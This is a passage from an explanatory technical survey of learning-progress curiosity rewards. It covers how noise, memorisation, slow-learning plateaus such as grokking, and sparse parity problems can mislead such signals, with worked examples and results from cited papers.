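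Hou and colleagues compare their method with rewards for error, disagreement or novelty, but not with other measures of progress. Their results are good evidence that a signed progress reward can work with images and with noise that the agent can switch on, conditions that Achiam and Sastry didn't test. But they don't show whether the error model does better than a slowly updated older copy of the predictor, or how much of the robustness comes from the logarithm.

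## When the learner memorises noise or keeps adjusting to it

Signed progress on predicting coin flips averages zero only if the learner measures its error on flips it hasn't trained on. If it measures its error on the same flip before and after training on it, the error falls every time, so averaging over a longer window doesn't remove the apparent progress.

### A running average and a coin

Take a learner that predicts a fair coin with a single number *w*, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. After each flip *c*, it moves *w* a tenth of the way towards the outcome:

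*w* ← *w* + α(*c* − *w*), with α = 0.1

The learner starts with its prediction *w* at 0.5, the best possible value. If the coin lands heads, the squared error is 0.25. The learner then moves *w* to 0.55, which reduces its squared error on the same flip to 0.2025, an apparent progress of 0.0475. But the prediction has become slightly worse, because its expected squared error on the next flip has risen from 0.25 to 0.2525.

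The learner keeps earning this reward for as long as it tosses the coin. In the long run, *w* fluctuates around 0.5 and the reward averages 2ασ² per flip, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. That is 0.05 for the fair coin and 0.018 for the bent one, so the noisier coin gives the higher reward, as it does when the learner is rewarded for raw error. A coin that always lands heads would give this learner a total of 0.25 before it had nothing left to learn, while the fair coin gives that much, on average, every five flips.

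The earlier limit on total reward doesn't apply because the sum no longer telescopes. The error after training on one flip (0.2025) doesn't cancel with the average error before training on the next (0.2525), because they come from different flips. The error rises by 0.05 from one to the other, but this doesn't reduce the learner's reward.

Smaller steps reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the learner averages all its flips equally, the hundredth flip moves its estimate a hundredth of the distance to that flip's outcome. The apparent progress on that flip averages 0.005, which is still 199 times the real progress.

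### Prediction gain and the fresh sample

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, call this measure prediction gain. They used it to choose which task a neural network should practise next. If θ stands for the network's parameters before training on an example *x*, and θ′ for its parameters afterwards, then

prediction gain = *L*(*x*, θ) − *L*(*x*, θ′)

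where *L* is the log-loss. This is essentially the simplified form in which Bhaskara and Wang write Schmidhuber's progress reward.

Graves and colleagues also work out how much of the gain is false. A network learns by computing a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, and then taking a small step the opposite way. For a step of size α, the loss on the training example falls by about α times the squared length of the gradient. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

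expected prediction gain ≈ α‖average gradient‖² + α × variance of the gradient

The first term is the real progress on the task, and the second is the part that noise can inflate. (The paper's printed formula leaves α out of the second term.) When *w* is 0.5, heads and tails push it equally hard in opposite directions, so the average gradient is zero and the whole reward comes from the variance.

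Self prediction gain corrects this by training on one example and measuring the change in loss on a second example from the same task. In the coin example, if the training flip was heads, a second head gives a gain of 0.0475 and a tail gives a gain of −0.0525. The average is −0.0025, exactly the amount by which the prediction got worse. However, single results now scatter by about 0.05 in both directions, so the learner needs to average many of them.

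A program that generates its own tasks can easily produce a second example. An agent exploring a world may have to wait until its next visit, then compare its old and new models on what it sees before training on it. Learning Progress Monitoring also scores its current model on a new observation.

| Signal | What it measures | Can noise inflate its average? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction gain | Fall in loss on the training example | Yes |
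| Gradient prediction gain | Squared length of the gradient | Yes |
| Self prediction gain | Fall in loss on a second example from the same task | No |
| Target prediction gain | Fall in loss on an example from the final task | No |
| Mean prediction gain | Fall in loss on an example from a randomly chosen task | No |
| Complexity gain | Increase in the information the network stores | Yes, while the network memorises it |

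To compute complexity gain, Graves and colleagues give each weight in the network a probability distribution instead of a single value. The divergence of these distributions from a reference distribution measures how much information the weights hold. The training loss includes this divergence, so the network should store information only when doing so reduces the prediction loss by more than it increases the divergence. Complexity gain is the change in divergence after an update. These changes add up to the final divergence minus the initial divergence, so noise can keep producing reward only while the network keeps storing more of it.

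A version that needs less computation uses the sum of the squared weights instead. Graves and colleagues found it unreliable unless the training loss penalised large weights, presumably because nothing else would make the network simpler when its data were uninformative.

### What the gains did in practice

Their experiment most relevant to noise used eleven streams of artificial text, generated by statistical models of the King James Bible. Each model had a number *n*, from 0 to 10, that set how much of the preceding text it could use. Text from models with a low *n* had little structure and was hard to predict however long the network trained. A good progress signal should therefore favour text from models with a high *n*.

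Three of the four complexity signals soon concentrated on *n* = 10. The loss-based signals also moved towards a high *n*, though more slowly and less decisively. Even prediction gain didn't settle on the noisiest text, *n* = 0. One likely reason is that the network trained on 32 sequences at a time, and averaging 32 independent gradients divides their variance by 32. The complexity signal that did best on a later task seemed to return to *n* = 0 late in training, so it didn't reliably avoid noise.

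In the other two experiments, the input determined the right answer. Prediction gain clearly sped up learning on 20 kinds of simple questions about short stories, compared with choosing tasks at random. Self prediction gain helped less. When the network had to copy sequences of bits several times, gradient prediction gain did much worse than random choice. Graves and colleagues conclude that prediction gain was the most consistent signal for networks trained in the usual way.

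So the biased signal did better than the corrected one. This is plausible when the tasks have little irreducible error, because the bias then rewards little noise and the second example mostly adds variance to the signal. The result doesn't make prediction gain safe for an agent that can choose pure noise.

### Networks that memorise random labels

The running average can't make lasting false progress on any particular flip, because each flip's effect on it fades. But a large network can memorise its whole training set. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomly relabelled every image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. They then trained ordinary image classifiers on it without changing the training settings.

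| Network | Accuracy on the random training labels | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks did no better on new images than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time, so they had learned nothing they could apply to those images. Another network learned 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Penalising large weights stopped AlexNet from fitting the random labels, but didn't stop the other kinds of network.

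A learner that measures progress on its training examples will record a drop in error rate from about 90% to almost zero on these random labels, and about the same drop on the true labels. Scoring the learner on a different training example, as self prediction gain does, won't help if the network has memorised that one too.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the networks could fit the random labels because each image kept the same label every time it came up. If they had redrawn the labels on every pass, memorising them would not have improved any future prediction. A fixed random list is therefore learnable, even though it has no pattern. Someone who memorises the code of a bicycle lock or a page of random digits makes fewer mistakes the next time, although knowing the digits is probably useless.

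So the fresh sample has to come from the situations in which the learner will need its knowledge. Memorising the labels of the 50,000 photographs is real progress only if the learner will keep seeing those photographs rather than new ones.

*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks trained on random labels learned useful features when the training also used altered copies of the images. Only the last layers fitted the random labels. But according to *On information captured by neural networks* (2023), memorising wrong labels typically makes a network considerably worse on new data, though some other kinds of memorisation help.

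### Charging for what the model stores

Schmidhuber's compression progress handles memorisation without testing the learner on fresh data. It treats the learner as a program that must reproduce everything observed so far, and scores it by the program's length in bits. The reward is the number of bits saved when a new program replaces the old one. Both programs must reproduce the same history, so the learner is scored on data it has trained on. This doesn't reward memorisation, because anything the program has memorised counts towards its length.

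Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. If a network memorises the labels, the written list is no longer needed, but the weights must hold the same information, so on average this saves no bits. Any fixed compression method can shorten at most about one in 500 random label sequences by ten bits or more.

The calculation changes if the same list of labels repeats. Recording every label over 100 passes takes 16.6 million bits, but a program can store the list once and repeat it. Compression progress therefore rewards memorising a fixed list that recurs, whether or not the list is useful, but not noise that changes each time.

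This only works if the penalty on the model grows with the amount of information it stores. Schmidhuber suggests that the improved compressor could be a neural network "with the same size" as the old one but better at predicting. If size means the number of weights, the penalty is the same before and after training and cancels when the learner computes its progress. Memorising the random labels would then count as 166,000 bits of progress. The small Inception network has about 1.65 million weights, which take up 53 million bits at the usual 32 bits each, so it has ample room for the labels without getting larger. The penalty has to depend on the information in the weights, as the divergence term in Graves and colleagues' training loss does.

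No general method can find the shortest program for a given history, so any real system has to approximate it. Testing the compressor on its entire history also takes a lot of computation, and Schmidhuber lists avoiding this as a problem for future work.

### Measuring how far the weights move

Another approach looks at changes in the learner's parameters instead of its errors. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, test a reward called weight change. For a running average, it equals the step size times the absolute error:

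weight change = α|*c* − *w*|

With a fixed step size of 0.1, the fair coin produces an average weight change of 0.05 per flip indefinitely, equal to its average prediction gain. Schmidhuber's observation that noise doesn't change a predictor much in the long run holds here for the net change in the weight, but the weight-change signal adds up the size of every update, including updates that cancel each other out.

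Linke and colleagues therefore change the learner rather than the reward. Their learner uses Autostep, which compares each new error with a fading record of earlier ones. It increases the step size when errors keep the same sign, because the prediction is lagging behind, and reduces it when errors keep changing sign, because the prediction is probably adjusting to noise. They call a learner that adjusts itself in this way introspective.

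Linke and colleagues argue that if a system can detect that one of its learners keeps adjusting to noise, the learner should be able to use the same information to slow its own learning. A simple reward can then rely on the learner to do this. They also show that, for an ideal Bayesian learner in a simple Gaussian case, the squared weight change is proportional to the information gain from the observation.

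One experiment tested this by giving an agent four sources of numbers to predict. One never changed, two varied randomly around zero, and one drifted, so there was always something new to learn about it. The agent chose one source at each of 50,000 steps, and the researchers measured how far its predictions were from the true averages. With fixed step sizes, weight change kept drawing the agent back to the two random sources. With Autostep, the agent came to favour the drifting one.

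Over 200 runs, weight change with Autostep gave the lowest average error, 0.108, compared with 0.292 for a reward based on squared error. Two other rewards gave 0.109 and 0.110. In a harder test with eight sources and 400 runs, weight change did significantly better than random choice and every other reward tested.

They also tested the two-window progress measure from Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, but took its absolute value. With fixed step sizes, only one of twelve combinations of window settings produced the right behaviour, and none did with Autostep. We can infer little about signed progress from this, because absolute values reward fluctuation even when the learner isn't improving.

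Autostep needs a fair amount of data to distinguish noise from a lasting change, and until then the agent spends more time on the random sources. Each learner in these tests had only one number to adjust. A network that can memorise thousands of labels is a much harder case, and Linke and colleagues leave larger systems to future work.

### Gradient-Momentum Coupling

In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi look at whether successive changes point the same way. They compare the gradient from a new observation with momentum, a fading average of earlier gradients. If a network is learning something steadily, its gradients keep pointing in similar directions and build up in the average. Gradients from noise mostly cancel out. The reward for an observation is

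*r* = (1/√*d*) Σ |*g*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ|

The sum runs over all *d* parameters of the network. For parameter *i*, *g*ᵢ is the gradient from the new observation and *m*ᵢ is the momentum. The scale *s*ᵢ is the larger of a fading average of the squared gradient and 0.0001 times a fading average of the squared parameter. This scale keeps parameters with large gradients from dominating the sum. The system computes the reward before it adds the new gradient to the averages, so it doesn't compare an observation with itself.

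Suppose the network has a single parameter and trains on one observation at a time. If every gradient is the same, the reward is 1. If the gradients have the same size but random signs, the momentum is typically about 2% of the size of a single gradient at the decay rate Blad and colleagues use, so the reward is about 0.02. The average reward stays above zero because the formula takes absolute values.

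In a network with many parameters, noise can also produce a reward because the network is learning something else. If the network is steadily learning one task, the parameters involved have large momentum. A noisy observation that affects the same parameters then produces a reward whichever way its gradients point.

Blad and colleagues tested the reward on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They sorted the classes into groups of one, two, three and four. Whenever the agent chose a group, it received an image from that group with a label drawn at random from the group's classes. A perfect predictor would therefore be wrong 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% of the time, respectively. In another condition, they drew random labels in much the same way but only once, so each image kept its label and the network could memorise it.

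They compared six ways of choosing what to practise, with 20 runs each. The figures below summarise the loss over all of training, relative to random choice, so lower is better.

| What the method rewards | Fixed labels, MNIST | Fixed labels, CIFAR-10 | Redrawn labels, MNIST | Redrawn labels, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prediction error | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 1.23 |
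| Gradient-Momentum Coupling | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Size of the gradient at the output | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| Size of the gradient over all parameters | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Absolute change in each group's loss | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

When the labels kept changing, the reward for prediction error drew the agent to the noisiest group. With Gradient-Momentum Coupling, the agent chose the noisy groups about as often as the others. Late in training, it chose the noise-free group slightly less often than the rest. By then the momentum was close to zero everywhere, but the noisy groups still produced sizeable gradients, while the noise-free group produced almost none.

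A perfect progress signal might also have led to nearly equal choices by the end, since the agent had little left to learn in any group. All the methods included an incentive to spread choices evenly. So the test shows that the reward resists noise, but not that an agent would leave noise for something it could still learn. Rewarding the absolute change in each group's loss resisted noise almost as well, though it required a separate record for every group and led to slower learning of the fixed CIFAR-10 labels.

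With fixed labels, Gradient-Momentum Coupling sent the agent first to the groups where the loss seemed to be falling fastest. The agent learned slightly faster this way than with random choice on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10. The reward therefore also encourages memorising arbitrary labels, as long as they don't change. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish useful from useless learning.

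They also tried the reward in MultiRoom, simple grid worlds where an agent has to open doors and cross several rooms to reach a goal. The agent sees only a small area in front of it, so whatever comes into view when it turns causes irreducible error. They took the 2017 curiosity method that predicts features the agent can affect, and replaced its reward for prediction error with Gradient-Momentum Coupling.

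Over 50 runs per version, the new reward did better than prediction error in worlds with three, four and six rooms, and its lead grew with the number of rooms. With six rooms, agents rewarded for prediction error spent most of their steps turning and did little better than agents with no curiosity reward, while agents with the new reward still learned to reach the goal. Both rewards had the same weight in training but are measured in different units, so some of the difference may come from their relative strength. Blad and colleagues didn't test another progress measure, so the results don't show whether the new reward is better than other ways of measuring progress.

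## When slow learning is mistaken for noise

Memorisation and fluctuation make a learner appear to progress on noise. A learner that measures its progress perfectly can still make the opposite mistake and abandon something it could have learned. The argument for leaving noise alone assumes that no progress now means nothing to learn later, which can be false for several reasons.

Learning may be too slow to detect, as with the slow activity, which needs windows of about 585 trials. The error may plateau, staying flat for a long time before it falls. The learner may lack a skill that the activity depends on, or the activity may follow a rule too complicated for this learner to tell from chance.

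Longer windows help only when learning is slow, because the expected error is then still falling. When the learner is on a plateau or lacks a necessary skill, the expected error is as flat as it is for coin flips, so even an exact estimate of its slope cannot distinguish a learnable task from noise.

### Three switches out of fifty

In one example of a sparse parity problem, a panel has fifty switches and a lamp. The lamp is on whenever an odd number of three particular switches are on, and the other 47 switches do nothing. The learner sees random settings of the switches and has to predict whether the lamp is on.

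A learner that has found two of the three switches still predicts no better than chance, because the remaining switch is on half the time and reverses the answer whenever it is on. The learner's error therefore doesn't fall until it has found all three.

The problem needs little data but a lot of searching. There are 19,600 ways to choose three switches from fifty, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 20 examples, usually only the right combination is left. A learner that improves its model by small steps doesn't eliminate combinations this way.

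Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on problems of this kind, with new random examples at every step. The problems had 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered. They tried 15 network designs, ranging from a single artificial neuron to a thousand, with 1 to 1,024 examples per step. For every combination, they found a step size at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps.

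With almost all the designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly. Barak and colleagues also prove that an idealised network with many inputs spends nearly all of its training time with an error rate of at least 49%. An agent that judged its progress by its error rate would have had almost no reason to continue until shortly before it succeeded.

Barak and colleagues conclude that training improves the networks steadily in a way that their error doesn't show. If the networks had just been guessing until they got lucky, some runs would have succeeded almost immediately, but none of a million did. The time a network needed also depended mainly on its initial weights and not on which examples it saw.

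Two of the designs had no plateau, and their error fell steadily from the start. A program that treats the examples as a system of equations can also solve the problem quickly if all the labels are correct. So whether there is a plateau depends on the learner as well as the task.

### Learning the rule after learning the examples

A plateau can also begin when the learner seems to have finished. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, on division modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to infer the arithmetic from the equations. They trained it on half of all possible equations and tested it on the other half.

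The network got nearly all its training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the test equations, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues call this late generalisation grokking.

The test accuracy stayed near chance during the delay, but the test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, as can happen when a network becomes more confident in its wrong answers. A learner using signed progress on new equations would have recorded a decline for most of that time and ranked division below a fair coin. On its training equations, it would have recorded rapid improvement and then none. A learner using absolute progress on new equations might have kept practicing division, but only because its predictions were getting worse.

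The million-step figure comes from conditions that Power and colleagues chose to make the delay obvious. They turned off weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other settings they tried. They typically found long delays when the training set was close to the minimum size the network needed to generalise. With larger sets, accuracy on training and test equations tended to rise together.

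Training on less data also lengthened the delay. On another task, when the network trained on between 25% and 30% of the equations, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the delay five to eight times as long. An agent that can collect new examples could therefore shorten its plateau if it has not already abandoned the task.

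Later studies found grokking in other settings. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of artificial data Power and colleagues had used. They attribute grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the network's weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in models as simple as linear regression.

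These experiments are strong evidence that long plateaus exist, but none of them let the learner choose what to practise, so they don't show how often a curious agent would come across one.

### Rules that look like chance

With some arithmetic rules, the transformer memorised the training equations but did not generalise to the others. One was *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, where it failed within the allowed training time even when it trained on 95% of the equations. This short formula determines every answer, but Power and colleagues write that "to such a model, the data is effectively random".

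Cryptographers design sequences that follow a rule but look random. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long stream of bits that no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses. Barak and colleagues mention several cryptographic schemes based on a version of the parity problem in which a few labels are wrong. Researchers believe no method can solve this version quickly.

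For a typical generator with a 128-bit key, a few hundred bits of the stream are normally enough to determine the key in principle. But trying every key would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion keys per second. If the noise floor is defined relative to the predictor, as it is for Bhaskara and Wang, then the stream is as unpredictable as coin flips for any learner that can't break the code. In that case, the learner is correct to measure zero progress and stop studying the stream.

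Leaving a pseudorandom stream becomes a mistake only if the learner later gets the key or a better method. The learner can't tell from the stream that this will happen, because a pseudorandom stream passes every feasible test for randomness. This limits every measure of curiosity, not just learning progress.

### How leaving an activity confirms itself

Once a learner leaves an activity that showed no improvement, it records no new errors there, so its estimate of progress stays at zero. Its record then looks the same as that of a learner that correctly stopped trying to predict coin flips.

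If the activity is just slow to learn, the learner can discover its mistake by returning for a long enough test, but on a plateau, returning usually makes the mistake look better supported. Suppose the plateau lasts 1,000 trials and the learner left after 100. Ten return visits of 50 trials each would add 500 accurate measurements showing no improvement.

Each of those visits still brings the learner closer to the end of the plateau if the learner keeps the changes it makes to its model. A network may lose those changes while it trains on something else, and visits that only test the learner, without training it, bring it no closer.

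### When following the fastest progress is the best policy

In 2012, Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer described a "strategic student" who must divide limited time among several topics and wants the highest average score. According to Ten and colleagues, the pair's main result was that always studying the topic that brings the greatest immediate improvement is optimal, or close to it, if returns diminish.

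Suppose the topics are independent, and each hour spent on a topic improves the score by less than the previous hour did. The student does best by collecting the largest gains available across all topics. Since the largest gains in each topic come first, the student can collect them by always spending the next hour on the topic where it will improve the score most.

Topics can also overlap, so that an hour spent on one reduces what the student can gain from another. The policy is then not always the best, but by a standard theorem it achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible improvement, as long as returns still diminish.

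Returns don't diminish at the start of an S-shaped learning curve, which is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Suppose a learner has two activities, both with an error rate of 0.5 at the start:

- The steady activity improves by 0.002 per trial until the learner masters it after 250 trials.
- The late activity doesn't improve for 50 trials, then improves by 0.01 per trial until the learner masters it after 100 trials.

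The learner knows the current slopes exactly and always chooses the activity with the steeper one, so it practises the steady activity. The table compares its average error on the two activities with that of a learner that masters the late activity before moving on to the steady one.

| Trials available | Average error, following the fastest progress | Average error, late activity first |
|---|---|---|
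| 60 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

With 200 trials, following the fastest progress leaves twice as much error. The learner would improve at the late activity by an average of 0.005 per trial over its full length, more than twice as fast as at the steady one, but the late activity's slope is zero at the start. More time doesn't necessarily help. Once the learner has mastered the steady activity, both slopes are zero, and it has no more reason to try the late activity than to toss a coin.

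With only 60 trials, though, following the fastest progress is slightly better. The break-even point is between 62 and 63 trials. Whether a learner should push through a plateau depends on how long it lasts, how much improvement follows and how much time is left, and the current slope doesn't measure any of these.

A smoother S-shaped curve causes a milder version of the same problem. In one model that Ten and colleagues discuss, the rate of improvement is proportional to *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the learner's competence between 0 and 1. The rate peaks when competence is one half, and at 1% competence it is only about a twenty-fifth of that peak. This explains why a learner might be most curious halfway through, but it gives a beginner little reason to start.

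Ten and colleagues also observe that theories of curiosity assume a learning curve and work out the consequences, without committing to testable claims about which curve is right. The optimality result alone therefore doesn't show that following progress is a good policy for people or robots, because that depends on the curves they actually face. According to Ten and colleagues, Lopes and Oudeyer also showed that a version of the policy with some random choices works well under fewer assumptions.

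### Going back now and then

A learner guided by learning progress can correct for mistaking slow learning for noise by occasionally returning to activities that seem hopeless. This works if it returns often enough, but the time this takes grows with the number of activities that really are hopeless.

Suppose 100 activities show no progress. One has a 1,000-trial plateau, and the other 99 are coin tosses. The learner can't tell them apart, so it divides its return visits equally. By the end of the plateau, it has tossed coins 99,000 times. Making the visits shorter or longer doesn't change this total much. If the learner reserves a tenth of its time for return visits, it needs about a million trials overall to get past the plateau.

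Rarer visits waste less time on coins but make the wait much longer. If the learner returns for 50 trials at a time, it needs 20 visits to get through the plateau. If those visits come at trials 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on, the twentieth comes after about 52 million trials.

Returning to abandoned tasks can make a learner less likely to give up permanently on one it could learn, but it also means the learner still spends some time on noise. How much time it should spend there depends on how many plateaus there are and how long they last, and the learner doesn't have that information.

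### Learning the prerequisites first

Return visits take much less time when the learner lacks a prerequisite, as with the household robot that can't repair a cupboard until it can handle tools. If practicing with tools produces progress, a robot that follows progress will learn to handle them first. It then only needs to notice that cupboard repair has become learnable. One round of checks after mastering a new skill may be enough, since improvement can begin right away.

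ZPDES, a tutoring system for schools, orders exercises to maximise each pupil's learning progress. Clement, Roy and Oudeyer (2024) say in *Improved Performances and Motivation* that earlier studies showed ZPDES improves learning. However, a school is a favourable setting because teachers don't normally set exercises whose outcomes are pure chance. If a pupil is making no progress on an exercise, a missing prerequisite is a much more likely explanation than noise.

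This defence works only if the learner can make measurable progress on the prerequisite. In the switch problem, finding two of the three switches brings no improvement, so the learner has no easier stage to complete first. A teacher could add one by connecting a second lamp to just two of those switches. The learner would then search 1,225 pairs, and after that the remaining 48 switches for the third, instead of 19,600 combinations of three.

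Barak and colleagues found a similar problem inside networks. They constructed a parity task on which a deep network couldn't beat chance when trained one layer at a time, but reached almost perfect accuracy when all its layers were trained together. Each layer was necessary, but none improved accuracy until the others were in place.

### Estimating what is left to learn

We could reward an agent for how much of its error it could eventually remove, rather than for how fast the error is falling. That amount is zero for a fair coin, but for the switch problem it is all of the error, even in the middle of the plateau, so the agent would have a good reason to keep working on it.

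The learner doesn't know its final error, so it has to estimate it. The table shows what several methods should give on average for a fair coin the learner already knows well, and for the switch problem while the learner's predictions are still at chance.

| What the method rewards | Coin | Switch problem during the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Error above the true noise floor | 0 | high |
| Error above the variance the network predicts | 0 | 0 |
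| Disagreement among several networks | about 0 | about 0, until one of them finds the rule |
| Information gain, calculated exactly | close to 0 | about 1 bit per example |
| Error above a learned estimate of final error | about 0 | about 0 |

#### Predicting the variance

The method in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* uses a network that predicts each part of the next observation and also how far off that prediction is likely to be. The reward is

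*r* = squared error − η × predicted variance

where η is a constant, normally 1. To learn the variance *v*, the network minimises

squared error / *v* + λ ln *v*

where λ is another constant. A large *v* makes the first term small, and the second term stops *v* from growing without limit. On average, the best value of *v* is the mean squared error divided by λ. With λ = 1, it is simply the mean squared error of the network's current predictions.

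The method therefore treats any persistent error as noise. If the network predicts 0.5 for a fair coin, scored as 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.25, so it learns a variance of 0.25 and the reward averages zero. During the plateau, the network also predicts 0.5 for the lamp, so it learns the same variance and the reward again averages zero.

The reward can even penalise learning. When the error starts to fall, the predicted variance may lag behind, and the reward is negative until it catches up. In the grid-world tests, the researchers set negative rewards to zero and used λ = 0.1. At that setting, the best value of *v* is ten times the mean squared error, so a fully trained variance prediction would leave almost no reward anywhere. They chose this value of λ because the network had tended not to predict uncertainty in those worlds.

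The method did resist noise. The agents explored worlds of four and six rooms, where one action filled about half of their next observation with random values. Agents using the method explored far more than agents rewarded for prediction error when this noise was present, and about as well when it was absent. But the researchers measured how many places the agents visited, so the tests don't show whether the agents would have stayed with something that was slow to learn.

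#### Comparing several models

Another approach trains several networks on the same experience and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. It assumes that the predictions differ on what the networks have yet to learn and converge once they have learned it. For a fair coin flip, all the networks should end up predicting a 0.5 probability of heads.

The networks may also agree because none of them has learned anything. During the parity plateau, they all perform at chance, and if they all predict about 0.5, there is no disagreement to reward. Disagreement appears as soon as one of them finds the rule. But Barak and colleagues found no runs that finished unusually early, so extra networks don't shorten the wait much.

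The results could be quite different during grokking. Networks that have memorised the training equations may give different wrong answers to the test equations, and that disagreement would give the agent a reason to stay. However, networks that have memorised random labels can also disagree about new images, even though those labels follow no rule they could discover.

The evidence for rewarding disagreement is mixed even on ordinary noise. An agent rewarded this way coped with the random values in the grid worlds just described. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* reports that the approach doesn't reliably resist random observations elsewhere, and in Kim and colleagues' virtual room, agents using it fixated on noise in seven of eight cases.

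#### Measuring the change in beliefs

Of the methods here, only information gain would, in principle, detect a parity plateau directly from the examples. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) define it as how much an observation reduces the entropy of the agent's beliefs about how the world works. They prove that rewards of this kind go to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain.

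An ideal learner that starts with all 19,600 combinations of switches equally likely gains almost a full bit of information from each of its first ten examples, because each one rules out about half of the remaining combinations. But after those ten examples, its expected loss on the next one has fallen only from 1 bit to 0.96. The loss drops to about 0.25 after 15 examples and below 0.01 after 20. So even the ideal learner goes through a short plateau, and it gains information fastest during that plateau.

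This works because the learner keeps track of every combination. With 1,000 switches, ten of which matter, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, so the learner would need an approximation. Caron and colleagues discuss several. One is a group of networks, but the networks can all be stuck on the same plateau. Another is the Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model. In its standard form with fixed model settings, the information gain depends on which inputs the learner has seen and not on the outcomes, so it would be the same for the lamp and for a coin tossed alongside each setting of the switches.

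The right answer also has to be among the possibilities the learner considers. Suppose a light alternates between on and off, but the learner considers only how often it is on, as if each observation were a coin toss. After 1,000 observations, the learner is nearly certain that the light is on half the time, and its expected information gain has fallen to about 0.0005 nats per observation. It still hasn't noticed the alternation, which would let it predict every observation.

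Bayesian models can also show delayed learning. Miller and colleagues found grokking in Gaussian processes and in Bayesian neural networks, which assign probabilities to different possible weights. Caron and colleagues showed that curiosity fades once the agent is certain, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent has discovered everything it could learn.

#### Learning to predict the final error

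Bhaskara and Wang come closest to rewarding removable error directly, because their second network, the critic, estimates the error that will remain at the end of training. In their 900-cell test grid, each cell in one half had a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit.

The table gives the average results over five runs of 35,000 steps. The error is for the learnable half only, so lower is better.

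| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error | Time in the learnable half, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Nothing (random choice) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Progress over one update | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The critic did well, and the progress reward did worse than random choice. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result to the variability of single measurements. They also measured progress on the observation the network had just trained on, which produces false progress on noise. The result is therefore evidence against this measure, not against learning progress in general. Random choice was also hard to beat, as they acknowledge, because the agent started next to the learnable half and nothing blocked its way.

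The final error isn't available during training, so the critic learns from the error left after each update. In the learnable half, the true noise floor was zero, but the critic's estimate followed the current error, rising for about the first 500 steps and falling only as the predictor improved. The patterns in this half were easy enough for the error to keep falling. If the predictor were stuck on a plateau, the error would stay at chance, the critic would learn that level, and the reward would vanish.

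Bhaskara and Wang describe a feedback loop that corrects the critic when its estimate is too low. The reward then stays high, so the agent keeps returning and the critic gets more data. An estimate that is too high doesn't get corrected this way, because the agent gets no reward, stays away and collects no data that would lower it.

Learning-progress signals treat whatever a particular network can't learn as noise, which is sensible if the network will never learn the pattern. But after a few hundred trials without improvement, the critic can't distinguish a network that will never learn it from one that would succeed after 10,000 trials.

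### Signs of progress inside the network

A learner could also look for changes in its own weights. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value. This distance showed progress while the error was still flat, and it distinguished a network learning parity from one training on noise.

The pushes from noise mostly cancel out, while each parity example adds a push that on average slightly favours the relevant inputs. Over *n* examples, the consistent part of these pushes grows in proportion to *n*, but the random part grows only with the square root of *n*. In a simplified case with 50 inputs, three of them relevant, the consistent part is roughly a fiftieth of the size of a single push, so it should start to stand out after about 50², or 2,500, examples.

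Gradient-Momentum Coupling might miss a parity signal this small, because the roughly 2% that noise typically leaves in the momentum is about as large. A longer average would separate the two more clearly but would respond more slowly when learning stops.

The learner still has to practise for thousands of trials before any progress can be detected in its weights. Barak and colleagues also knew that the task was parity, and it is not clear that the same measurement would work for a robot learning a physical skill. Even a reliable sign of hidden progress would show only that the learner is making progress. To decide whether to stay with the task, it would also need to know roughly how much of the plateau is left.

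## When the environment or the learner changes

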